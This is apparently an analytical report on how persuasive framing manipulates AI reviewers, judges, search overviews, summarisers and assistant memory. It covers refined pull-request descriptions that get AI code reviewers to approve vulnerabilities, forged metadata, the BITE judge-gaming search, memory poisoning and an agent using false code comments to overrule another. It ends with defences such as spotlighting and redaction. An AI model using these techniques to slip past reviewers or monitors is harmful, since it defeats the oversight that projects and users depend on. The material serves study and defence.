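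The attack failed only on a vulnerability in pgAdmin, a database administration program, that involved `eval()`, a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged the call in every round, regardless of the description. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute this to CodeRabbit's simpler reasoning. If they are right, a crude rule that always flags a dangerous function has an advantage over a reviewer that a description can mislead, although the rule would also flag harmless uses.

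### How often an approval holds

An attacker who stops at the first approval may just have been lucky, because the same tool can give different verdicts on the same pull request. The researchers therefore reran the review of each approved change five times. Approvals held in 76% of reruns for Claude Code and 66% for CodeRabbit.

These rates give a better estimate of how often the attack would succeed on the real system. If the attacker submitted each approved version once, the expected number of approvals would be 0.76 × 17 + 0.66 × 15, or about 23 of 33 (69%). This is well below the headline figure of 97%, but still very high for known vulnerabilities. A more patient attacker could rerun each version privately and submit only those that passed every time.

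In the Claude Code experiments, the same model wrote the arguments and reviewed them, which may have helped the attacker. The researchers did not test human reviewers, but they expect the generated descriptions would make people suspicious. The attacker needs a good copy of the target, which was easy to make in these experiments because open-source projects often publish their review instructions. The hosting supplier can buy the same assistant its customer uses, but it can't see the risk officer's task prompt or the other documents in the pipeline.

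### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even without learning anything from rejection, an attacker gains from trying repeatedly. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

P(success within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 50 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
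|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 59 |
| 14% | 78% | 99.9% | 20 |

At $2 each, 59 attempts would cost $118. A reviewer that catches 95% of attacks can therefore offer little protection against someone with a private copy, provided the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

The chance of approval often varies between pull requests. Alexopoulos and colleagues resubmitted every rejected plain pull request ten times without changing it. Claude Code approved 7 of 160 submissions (4%) and CodeRabbit approved 11 of 130 (8%). If every pull request had the same chance, about 36% of those sent to Claude Code and 59% of those sent to CodeRabbit would have passed at least once. Only two of 16 and two of 13 did, so a few borderline changes accounted for all the approvals.

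The average chance of success per attempt doesn't reliably predict how many different changes will eventually pass review. Suppose half the changes have a 28% chance of passing on each attempt and half have none. The average is 14%, but ten attempts would get only about 48% of the changes through, compared with 78% if every change had a 14% chance. Repetition helps only when the verdict is uncertain, so retrying won't get a change through if the reviewer always finds the same good reason to object.

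### Why refinement works better than repetition

Refinement can change the chance itself. Each new draft responds to the objection that sank the last one, so the attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. If pᵢ is the chance that draft i passes given that all the earlier ones failed, the formula becomes

P(success within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In a hypothetical example, if an attacker makes four attempts and each has a 5% chance of success, at least one succeeds 19% of the time. If the chances instead rise from 5% to 15%, 30% and 50% as the drafts improve, at least one succeeds 72% of the time.

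Alexopoulos and colleagues tested whether the feedback mattered by comparing refinement with fresh drafts. For each of the 17 cases where the first draft had failed but refinement had later succeeded, their model wrote ten descriptions from scratch, without seeing any review. Ten was also the maximum number of refinements.

| | Claude Code | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh drafts approved | 13 of 90 (14%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
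| Cases with at least one approved fresh draft | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Same cases after refinement | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

The fresh drafts that passed were also fragile. None passed all five reruns, and the best passed three.

This comparison is biased towards refinement, because the researchers included only cases where refinement had already succeeded, which left out the pgAdmin vulnerability. Even if a fresh draft had succeeded there, the totals would be 17 of 18 for refinement and eight of 18 for fresh drafts. The selection can't explain most of that gap, so the feedback probably helped.

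A written explanation may be especially useful to an attacker. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents revised 100 patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected. The agents fixed the problem in 8% of cases when given only the verdict and in 21% when given an explanation. They were trying to repair the code honestly, but the paper argues that an attacker could use the same explanations to decide what to change. It also argues that rewriting a description cannot supply a check the reviewer has asked for. An attacker who also revises the code can add the check, but gains nothing unless some exploitable flaw survives.

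Whoever runs the reviewer needs to tell honest contributors why a change failed, but an attacker can use the same explanation to work out which argument to prepare. If the reviewer replied that "the report does not explain the 41 unrecognised downloads", the hosting supplier would know to add an explanation for them.

### Forged metadata without any feedback

Refinement isn't always necessary. Shahriar and colleagues tested an attacker who never sees a verdict and doesn't know which model is reviewing the code. Their simulated scanner gave a model the code change and its metadata, such as the title, author, description and commit message (a note saved with the change). The attacker is a contributor who controls all this text and can forge the author's identity, which is more access than an ordinary outside contributor has.

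The researchers moved the three cues from their controlled experiment into this metadata. The halo cue was the name and email address of a well-known maintainer, supported by a suitable title and branch name. The framing cue was a general remark in the description about the delays that false alarms cause. The anchor was a list of named tools whose checks the code had supposedly passed. They avoided claiming outright that the code was safe because they thought it would look suspicious.

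For each model, they first found the vulnerabilities that it detected with no metadata. They then added the forged metadata and measured

attack success = (detections that changed to "safe") / (detections made without metadata)

The headline figure of 97% is this share for Llama 3.3, the most affected model, with all three cues present. Its denominator excludes the vulnerabilities that the model had already missed.

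The last column of the next table shows the combined rate expected if the three cues acted independently. A detection would then survive only if it survived all three cues, so the repeated-attempt formula gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), where a, b and c are the separate rates.

| Model | Forged author | Remark about delays | Passed checks | All three | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
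| Llama 3.3 | 21.5% | 76.9% | 67.4% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Llama 4 | 23.4% | 63.5% | 42.5% | 92.9% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.1% | 91.9% | 52.7% | 92.6% | 97% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 14.7% | 89.8% | 28.3% | 88.7% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 4.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 25.1% | 5.9% | 45.5% | 35% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6.2% | 31.7% | 10.3% | 33.1% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.0% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 57% |

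Combining the cues helped most with Mistral, Llama 4 and Gemini. Mistral's result is about what we would expect if the cues acted independently, while Gemini's is ten points above what we would expect, so the cues may have reinforced each other there. For GPT 5.2, the remark about delays already suppressed more than 90% of the detections that either of the other cues could suppress, so adding those cues could suppress few more.

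Claude was less affected by all three cues together than by any one of them. Every pair of cues was also less effective than its stronger cue alone, although the difference was small for the forged author with the passed checks (22.1%, compared with 23.0% for the forged author alone). Shahriar and colleagues suggest that combining cues dilutes them. Another possibility is that so much reassurance looks suspicious, as it did to the agents in the template tests. An attacker without feedback can't know that adding a cue has made the attack weaker.

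These figures probably overstate the effect of the forgery itself. The baseline had no metadata, so genuine metadata might have changed some verdicts too. The measure also counts only detections that disappeared and ignores new ones. The scanner received isolated functions, whereas the agents that resisted fixed templates could inspect the rest of the project and its history. That difference, along with the choice of models, may explain why fixed text worked so well on the scanner but so badly on the agents.

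### Searching for a judge's stylistic preferences

Many developers use language models as judges to grade answers or rank other models' outputs. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes one or more samples and an evaluation context, such as instructions and criteria, and returns a score, a ranking or a selection. A score is useful to an attacker because it shows small improvements that an approve-or-reject verdict would hide.

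Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, built an attack called BITE around this signal. It treats the choice of edits as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others whose payouts are still uncertain. In BITE, each machine is one of eight kinds of edit, including making an answer longer or more cheerful, adding formatting or an emoji, and citing an authority.

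BITE keeps the three highest-scoring versions of an answer. In each round, it picks one at random and converts it, together with the question, into a list of numbers x. It then chooses the edit b with the highest value of

x·θ_b + α √(xᵀ A_b⁻¹ x)

The first term predicts how much edit b will raise the score, using weights θ_b fitted to earlier results. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A_b records the situations in which BITE has already tried the edit, so the bonus shrinks as BITE tries the edit more, and α sets how much the attack explores. A helper model makes the edit, the judge scores the new version, and BITE updates its predictions from the change in score. The attack stops after 25 rounds.

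Across five judges, the average gain ranged from 1.35 points for Llama 3.3 to 2.01 for Qwen3. Yang, Hooi and colleagues scored single answers from 1 to 9 and used shorter scales for comparisons between two answers. In a case study on automated peer review, DeepSeek-R1's average score rose from 5.67 to 7.63, but o3-mini's rose only from 7.43 to 7.67. According to the paper's appendix, the edited texts in this case study were reviews of papers, so the result doesn't directly show that authors could inflate the scores of their own papers.

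The search procedure contributed little of this gain. Choosing the edits at random, with everything else the same, lowered the final answers' scores by only 0.105 points on average in direct comparisons. With eight edits and 25 rounds, BITE can try each edit only about three times, which gives it little data to learn from. Most of the benefit seems to come from making varied edits and keeping the best result. Keeping the highest of many scores also favors lucky ones, so some of the gain may be noise in the judge's scores.

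Some of the edits also change more than style. One adds an invented book citation, and another can claim that most earlier evaluators gave the answer full marks. In the terms used for the incident report, the first is false evidence and the second is an invented anchor. GPT-5 rated how well each kind of edit preserved the original meaning on a scale from −1 to 1, giving longer wording 1.0 and invented citations 0.72.

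Answers tuned for one judge often failed with another. All the judges tended to favour longer answers and italics, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 rewarded special characters while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them. It is therefore more important for an attacker to have a copy of the particular judge they are targeting. In the web-agent benchmark, by contrast, texts that worked on the most resistant model usually worked on the others, perhaps because models are more alike in their susceptibility to persuasion than in their response to punctuation.

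### Training a rewriter for search overviews

Search engines increasingly show an AI overview, an answer that a model writes from the search results, with links to a few of them. A seller that wants its page cited gets less feedback than BITE does, because it can see only whether the overview cites the page.

Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, trained a small model to write text for an AI search overview system. He used real search results for product queries. Each result had a web address, a title and a snippet (a short extract from the page). His simplified overview system, usually running on GPT-4.1 nano, picked the three most relevant results from a list of up to ten but did not write an answer.

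The rewriter could change only the snippet. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's behaviour more likely when that behaviour is rewarded. The rewriter produced eight versions of each snippet, and training favoured those that received more reward than the others. The reward depended mainly on whether the system picked the result, and less on whether the snippet stayed close to its original length. Without the length component, the rewriter simply made its snippets longer than competing snippets.

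The first attempts failed. Training began to work after Smirnov let the rewriter see the competing snippets. He concludes that the system's preferences are relative, so a snippet has to beat the particular results around it. This is plausible for a system that must pick three out of ten. But he also dropped an earlier training stage and added new instructions at about the same time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

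The rewriter could also copy from the rival snippets it was shown. In one example, the overview system had not picked Walmart's snippet for Starbucks gift cards in any of the seven tests, but it picked two rewritten versions. One of these included delivery or in-store pick-up, which Best Buy's snippet mentioned but Walmart's original did not. Smirnov had left out a reward for staying close to the original text because it slowed training, so some of the improvement may come from claims that the page doesn't support.

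He also tried to get irrelevant or harmful content into the results, and two of his three attempts failed. When he added such text to the snippet being rewritten, the rewriter relied on the rival snippets and left the text out. When he put it in the title, the overview system did not pick the result. In the third attempt, he edited a rival's snippet to suggest using watch bands to tie people up. The rewriter copied part of the suggestion, and the system cited the result. This success comes from a single query, but it suggests that an honest seller's own optimisation tool could pick up text that someone else has planted.

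The method worked against GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano, but the reward never rose against GPT-5 mini. Smirnov found that shuffling the web addresses changed GPT-5 mini's choices more than shuffling the snippets did. He suggests that the model relied mainly on the address, which the rewriter could not change, but says his small rewriter may also not have explored enough alternatives.

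## How intermediary applications pass the bias on

A shopper who reads an AI search overview may never open the pages behind it. The overview is an intermediary, an application that stands between the original document and the final reader. Summarisers, meeting notetakers and an assistant's memory are intermediaries too, and companies often connect several of them. The hosting supplier's slanted account of the incident can therefore reach people and programs that never receive its report, and by then the account may look like the customer's own record.

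### How an opinion becomes a record

Suppose the report opens with "We consider this a minor configuration matter, now closed." It then gives the six hours of exposure and the 41 unexplained downloads, and warns that the missing logs prevent a full count. An appendix contains a comment from one of the supplier's own engineers, who thinks an outsider may have copied the folder. The customer's summariser condenses the report, another program files a note in the supplier records, and months later a second model uses those records to advise a manager on renewing the contract. This is one way it could go:

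| Stage | What the next reader receives | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "A minor configuration error exposed invoices for six hours. There were 41 unrecognised downloads. The matter is closed." | The words "we consider", the warning about the logs, the engineer's dissent |
| Stored note | "3 March: minor configuration incident, resolved." | The downloads and the length of the exposure |
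| Second model's advice | "One minor incident on record. No reason to delay renewal." | Any sign that the customer never assessed the incident itself |
| Manager's decision | A renewed contract | The occasion for anyone to ask for the original report |

Most of these edits are defensible on their own, since summaries have to leave things out and notes have to be short. The most damaging one drops only the words "we consider", which turns the supplier's opinion ("We consider this minor") into a claim about the incident ("A minor configuration error"). The original wording stays true even if the incident was serious. A later reader of the edited version has no reason to discount the word "minor", because nothing shows that an interested party chose it.

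The note deserves no more trust than the report did, because all the evidence in it came through the supplier. But the second model also has an apparently good reason to trust it, since it is a genuine document from the company's own files.

Intermediaries can also hinder the attacker. A summariser might drop the word "minor" but keep the 41 downloads, which would remove the supplier's framing. The effect of an intermediary therefore depends partly on how often summaries change a text's tone, and in which direction.

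### Distortion without an attacker

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured this for ordinary summaries. Nobody had tampered with the documents or asked the models for a slant. The models summarised Amazon product reviews and broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers calculated

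framing change = (summaries whose label differs from the original's) / (all summaries)

The average was 26.42%. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gave 21.86% for four models. The whole increase comes from two newer models that Alessa and colleagues added after a reviewer asked about them. Averaged over the reviews and the interviews, the results are:

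| Model | Changed the sentiment | Favoured early text |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models (average) | 21.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.2% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36.9% | 16.3% |
| All six (average) | 26.4% | 10.1% |

The newer models did worse on both measures. But all six are small or old by current standards, so the figures may not apply to an assistant a large company would buy today.

Some of the changes are probably labelling errors. When the researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, it matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabels 8% of texts at random, its labels for an original and a perfectly faithful summary will disagree about 15% of the time. Three of the older models had framing-change rates close to that on the Amazon reviews, between 14.5% and 16%. Labelling errors are likely to cause less disagreement than this estimate, because when GPT-4o-mini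 mislabels a review, it will often mislabel the summary in the same way, and the two labels will agree.

For the early-text measure, the researchers split each original into three equal parts and compared the summary with each part by cosine similarity. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if

sim(summary, beginning) > sim(summary, middle) + 0.05

This happened in 10.12% of cases on average. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold of 0.05 is a rule of thumb. Even a good summary may resemble the first third of a text most, because that part tends to introduce the subject. The area chair who handled the paper doubted the assumption that every part of an interview matters equally, because if it did, there would be no point in summarising it. Still, the result gives the supplier a reason to put its verdict in the first paragraph and the downloads further down.

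### What the purchase experiment tested

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a study in which 70 people said whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, without spending any money. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a model's summary of a review and in 52% after reading the original. The study's best-known result, that people were "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary, refers to this difference of 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%.

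Alessa and colleagues deliberately picked extreme cases. In their reply to a reviewer, they explain that the experiment used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. This error was rare, affecting 3.7% to 4.0% of the Amazon summaries in the earlier version's breakdown of the four older models. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The experiment therefore shows how much a badly distorted summary can matter, but is weak evidence about the effect of summaries in general.

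It also lacked a group that read accurate summaries. A summary is shorter than a review as well as more positive, so the comparison can't separate the effects of length and tone. The reported chi-squared statistic is 78. For a comparison of two groups on a yes-or-no choice, that statistic can't exceed the number of choices, so the 70 participants must have made several choices each. The test treats every choice as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result, though a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

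A reviewer also objected that the study had no human summarisers for comparison, and the researchers agreed that they could not say whether models distort more than people do. The experiment supports one link in the chain from the invoice case: if a summary makes a worrying document seem reassuring, people who read only the summary are likely to act on it.

### What the application cuts before the model reads

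Distortion can begin before the model writes anything. On a long task, the full history of requests, documents and tool outputs may not fit in the context window, so the application selects some of it, cuts some and rewrites the rest. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, represents an agent's action as

a = M(E(H))

where H is the full history, E is the software that assembles the context and M is the model. The space left for history is the size of the window minus the fixed material (system prompt, tool descriptions and current request) and the room reserved for the answer. He measures pressure on that space by

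ρ = (length of the material competing for space) / (space available for it)

Suppose an application allows 8,000 tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a model processes. The fixed material takes 3,000 and the answer needs 1,000, which leaves 4,000 for the documents. If the incident report and its appendices run to 6,000, ρ is 1.5 and the application has to shorten them by at least a third, by removing or condensing text.

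The application's rule determines what is lost. If the application discards the oldest text, it may discard the supplier's opening verdict. If it keeps only the beginning and the end, a supplier who knew this could put the downloads in the middle of a long report. If it replaces old text with a running summary, the summary can omit hedges and attributions, as in the table above.

Santos-Grueiro studied a related problem, the loss of an operator's rules. In one of his examples, a rule lets an agent delete release files only if a check succeeds. The assembler can drop the rule, keep its wording but attach it to the wrong files, or weaken it to something like "clean up when appropriate". The customer in the invoice case might have a rule that staff must escalate any incident with unrecognised downloads. A long enough report could push that rule out of the context, even if the supplier didn't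 know it existed.

To test this, he replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, while artificially increasing the pressure. Rules in a protected area always survived, but rules stored as ordinary history often did not. With an AutoGen setting that keeps only the beginning and end of the history, 43% of these ordinary rules survived at ρ = 0.5 and none at ρ = 3. An OpenHands setting that summarises old material weakened them once the pressure was high enough to trigger a summary.

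The original recordings were far from these conditions, with a highest ρ of 0.113. In a separate test, five models proposed no unsafe action in any of 90 runs, even though some runs had missing or damaged rules. So an assembler can lose important text, but Santos-Grueiro did not find that the loss made models act unsafely. Losing evidence might do more harm than losing rules, because a model can infer that it should be careful about deleting files but not that there were 41 unexplained downloads.

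### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants save facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft described companies trying to plant endorsements of themselves in this memory, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company's website shows a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which links to the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

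If the assistant saves that line, it will later treat it as the user's own preference. In the contract example, the supplier's authorship disappeared gradually, but here the record is wrong from the start because the company's words reach the assistant as if the user had typed them. The method also differs from embedding requests in a document, since those requests at least arrive as part of the document.

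Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in industries including health and finance, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole passages of sales copy. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers promote them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust comments that strangers post there.

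These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the line or whether any later recommendation changed. It notes that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a vendor after clicking such a button is hypothetical.

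The hosting supplier could put one of these buttons on its status page. Months later, the risk officer might ask the assistant to weigh the supplier's account of an incident against a complaint from another customer. A stored line calling the supplier an authority on security would then act as an authority cue, and the risk officer would probably not remember where the line came from.

### Speaking for the notetaker

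Companies increasingly use software to write the minutes of their meetings. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, predict that people will learn to tailor what they say to this software more than to their colleagues. They call this AI summarisation optimisation, after the search-engine optimisation that websites use to rise in search results. A speaker might announce that a point is the main outcome, keep it short, repeat it, contrast it with a less welcome point, and make it early in the meeting or when the subject changes. Many notetakers use headings such as "Action items", so a sentence that echoes a heading may be more likely to appear under it.

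On a call about the invoices, the supplier's account manager could open with "The main outcome here is that the matter is closed" and repeat it before hanging up. The risk officer might object at length in between. Everyone on the call would know the point was disputed, but someone reading only the notes might find a single agreed outcome.

Evron and Schneier argue from earlier findings that summarisers give too much weight to early text and to sentences that already sound like a summary, but they did not test any notetaker. The cognitive-bias study makes their prediction more plausible, because its interviews are also transcripts of speech and Gemma 3 favoured their opening third in 17.6% of summaries. A direct test would take two copies of a meeting transcript, reword one speaker's points in one of them, and compare how often the notes included those points and how often they left out the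 objections.

A good chair also says clearly what the meeting has decided, so speaking this way isn't always manipulation. A notetaker that ignored such statements would be worse at its job. The problem arises when one party announces an outcome that the others have not accepted.

### Suggested prompts

An outside attacker rarely controls the task prompt but can influence it through suggested prompts. Chatbots display questions for users to click, browser extensions rewrite users' questions, and websites publish collections of ready-made prompts. In *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2025), the attacker supplies such a prompt to make the model mention a particular brand, party or country more often.

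The attacker takes an innocent prompt, replaces a few words with synonyms and checks in advance which version best promotes the target. At most, this raised how often a model mentioned the target by 78.3 percentage points. In an earlier test with whole paraphrases, one change of wording took a model from never mentioning a target to always mentioning it. These are the most extreme cases, so typical effects would be smaller.

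Lin and colleagues also ran a user study in which people pretended to shop with a chatbot, half of them using altered prompts. Participants could not tell the altered prompts from the originals, and those who received them were more likely to notice the promoted brand in the answers. Because the user sends the prompt, the biased answer looks like an ordinary response to their own question.

An application for reading incident reports might suggest the prompt "Summarise the problem and how the supplier resolved it". A risk officer who clicks on it has assumed that the supplier resolved the problem. The developer may have written the prompt to save time, with no wish to help any supplier.

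### Hidden steering by the application

The company that runs an application can bias its answers without using any words. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, explains how this could work. A language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every token) a probability P(w). Before the application picks one, it can adjust the probabilities with a scoring function s and a strength λ:

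P′(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(λ s(w))

Suppose a model is describing the invoice incident and gives "minor" a probability of 20%, "serious" 30% and all other words 50%. If the operator sets λs to ln 2 for "minor" and to zero for every other word, the weight of "minor" doubles. Once the probabilities are rescaled to total 100%, "minor" has 33% and "serious" has 25%. Both words remain possible, so no single answer looks censored.

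Camargo also proves that outsiders can't identify such a policy from the answers alone. Let Q be any set of probabilities that the operator would like, as long as the original model gives every word in it some chance. The operator can obtain Q exactly by choosing

s(w) = (1/λ) ln [Q(w) / P(w)]

because P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w). A different model with no steering could have the same probabilities Q. The two systems would then give identical answers, and somebody who saw only those answers could not say whether the bias came from the model or from the application around it.

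The paper is theoretical and presents no evidence that any company steers its assistant this way. Its proof also leaves the risk officer one useful test, which is to run a matched pair many times and see whether the supplier's words contribute to the bias. If bias remains with the neutral version, the officer can't tell from the answers which part of the application causes it.

### Does framing fade as it travels?

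A simple model shows why this question can have two answers. Suppose several programs summarise a document in turn, and each sees only the previous summary. Let r be the chance that a slanted text produces a slanted summary, and g the chance that a neutral text does. If bₙ is the chance that the text is slanted after n summaries, then

bₙ₊₁ = r bₙ + g (1 − bₙ)

The difference between a chain that starts with a slanted document and one that starts with its neutral twin is (r − g)ⁿ. With invented values of r = 0.9 and g = 0.2, the chain develops like this:

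| Number of summaries | Slanted after a slanted original | Slanted after a neutral original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| 2 | 83% | 34% | 49 points |
| 3 | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| 10 | 68% | 65% | 3 points |

The attacker's contribution fades at every step, while the neutral document becomes steadily more slanted because the summarisers add their own slant. A researcher who measured only the slant of the neutral chain would conclude that bias grows, and would need to compare matched pairs to see that the attack's effect fades.

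Missing facts are different because a later summariser can't restore what it never received. Suppose each summary keeps the supplier's verdict with a probability of 95% and the 41 downloads with a probability of 80%, independently. The chance that the verdict survives without the downloads is 19% after one summary and 42% after three. The verdict can therefore become harder to challenge even if the slant gets no stronger.

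These numbers are illustrative, and real values of r and g would vary with the model, the document and the instructions. Some evidence from real systems suggests that framing can pass from one model to another. In VulTrial, for example, one agent used false code comments to overcome another agent's objections, but that was a single exchange and doesn't show what would happen over a longer chain.

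Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, found that a bias can grow during distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". An attacker added 25 biased examples to the teacher's training data, 0.25% of the total. On the targeted task, the teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. When the attacker aimed for a broader effect, the student showed the bias 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher on tasks the student had not trained on.

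Reading a slanted note doesn't permanently change a summariser, so we can't use this result to predict what happens in the invoice chain. The result would become relevant if the customer trained a cheaper model on its assistant's old summaries.

### Counting one report twice

Intermediaries can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose the risk officer starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that the incident was harmless, which is odds of 1 to 4. The supplier's report is reassuring, and such a report is three times as likely after a harmless incident as after a harmful one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this factor:

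(1/4) × 3 = 3/4, or a probability of 3/7 ≈ 43%

Now suppose the risk officer never sees the report. They receive a summary of it from the supplier records and another from the notes of a meeting where somebody presented it. If they treat the two as independent, they multiply by three twice:

(1/4) × 3 × 3 = 9/4, or a probability of 9/13 ≈ 69%

The evidence hasn't changed, but the incident now looks probably harmless instead of probably harmful. A third summary treated the same way would raise the probability that it is harmless to 87%. If the risk officer closes cases that look more likely harmless than not, they will close this one only because of the duplication.

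The correct factor for the second summary depends on what the first has already revealed:

P(second summary | first summary, harmless) / P(second summary | first summary, harmful)

If the second summary only repeats the first, this ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 43%. If it includes something the first left out, such as the 41 downloads, the ratio may well be below 1, and the risk officer should become more worried. A second summary can therefore help, but only because it may reveal more of the same report.

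A language model probably doesn't carry out this calculation, but it makes the same mistake if it treats repetition as corroboration. A careful person can easily make it too. When ten citations all appear in the supplier's own document, a reader can see that they came through the supplier. But two summaries in different files, with different dates and wording, look like separate accounts of the incident. The risk officer can tell that they repeat a single report, and count it once, only if each summary includes a record of its source.

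## Defences that change what the model reads

The developer of the risk officer's pipeline can change the supplier's report before it reaches the model. The software can mark the report as untrusted, cut passages, have another model rewrite it, or supply other evidence to weigh against it. Marking is the best known of these methods, but researchers developed it to stop planted commands, and it does little to counter framing.

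### Marking the report as data

The simplest mark is a delimiter, a tag or row of symbols at each end of the document, with a system prompt explaining that everything in between is data. An attacker who guesses the closing delimiter can type it into the document. In 2024, Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting, a stronger family of marks. One version replaces the spaces in the document with an unusual character, which marks every word as part of the document. Another encodes the whole document in a form that a capable model can still read. According to Breitinger and colleagues, spotlighting cut the success rate of planted commands from over 50% to below 2%. Hines and colleagues warned, however, that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

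Breitinger and colleagues still recommend this method for forensic software. They suggest wrapping the result of every tool call in a marked envelope, which they consider stronger than a warning in the system prompt, though they tested neither. They also point out that current defences are designed for attacks that arrive as instructions. DataSentinel, for example, adds its own instruction and raises an alarm if the document makes the model abandon it, so it has nothing to detect in a document that contains only a false claim.

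With the spaces replaced, the supplier's opening would read "This^report^records^a^minor^configuration^matter,^now^closed." The model can identify exactly which words came from the document, but the marking leaves the word "minor" in place. The model also can't ignore the marked text, because the risk officer has asked for a summary of it.

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, compared planted commands with something closer to framing. Their models had to recognise spam, toxic comments and negative film reviews. The attacker added a false rule for making the decision, such as a rule that only emails with active links count as spam. The added text then checked the message against the rule and reached the wrong verdict, without ordering the model to do anything. The researchers tried three defences in the prompt: an instruction, a reminder, and a "sandwich" that encloses the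 document between instructions. Averaged over the three tasks, these are the shares of correct verdicts that the small model Qwen3-4B changed:

| Added text | No defence | Instruction | Reminder | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command using several tricks at once | 56.3% | 24.5% | 37.5% | 38.3% |
| False rule with worked reasoning | 86.9% | 83.2% | 82.1% | 86.9% |

The defences made the command much less effective but barely affected the false rule. But a command that gradually led up to its order succeeded every time, with or without a defence.

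Much of the effect came from the worked reasoning. Without it, and with no defence, the false rule changed 52.0% of verdicts. Since that reasoning ends in a verdict, the difference is partly an anchoring effect. The result comes from one small model, and a false statement about the task is a stronger manipulation than mild wording. None of the three defences is spotlighting itself, but spotlighting would only mark more clearly where the rule came from, which would not determine whether the model follows the rule.

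### Cutting out the author's account

Redaction removes the persuasive text. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried it on the pull requests whose refined descriptions had led Claude Code and CodeRabbit to miss vulnerabilities. They removed the description first. If the reviewer still missed the vulnerability, they also removed the commit message and the code comments. In a further experiment, they removed the description and either the commit message or the code comments, but not both.

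| Text removed | Claude Code failed to reject | CodeRabbit failed to reject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Description | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
| Description and commit message | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description and comments | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| All three | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

The second row includes three unclear verdicts, in which the reviewer advised caution without rejecting the change. Claude Code gave four clear approvals and CodeRabbit gave nine.

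Four changes still passed with all three texts removed, and these were the same four that had passed with a plain description at the start. The other 28 had passed only with persuasion. Removing the description exposed 16 of them, and removing the other two texts exposed the remaining 12.

Partial redaction is risky because either the comments or the commit message could be enough to bias the model. In CodeRabbit's results, one change still passed when only the comments remained, and a different one passed when only the commit message remained.

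Redaction works well here because the reviewer still has the changed code, the rest of the project and the history of the original fix, none of which depends on what the attacker wrote in the description. Alexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can learn what a developer intended from descriptions and commit messages, which may not be clear from the code alone. All 33 changes in their experiment were harmful, so it can't measure how many honest changes a reviewer would wrongly reject without that information.

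The attacker had also refined the text against reviewers that could read all of it. An attacker who expected redaction could move the argument into function names or a documentation file, which these redactions would leave in place. The 28 recoveries are good evidence that the persuasive text caused the approvals, but weaker evidence that redaction would stop an attacker who had prepared for it.

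### Judging the code before reading the comments

Isolation delays the persuasive text instead of deleting it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested this against the false code comments of their ALIBI attack. A separate call analysed the code with the comments stripped out, and the detector received that analysis before it read the full version. They also tested two defences that changed only the prompt. The first told the detector to treat every comment as untrusted and rely only on code it could see. The second also told it to reach a verdict from the code first and revise it only if it found a genuine mistake.

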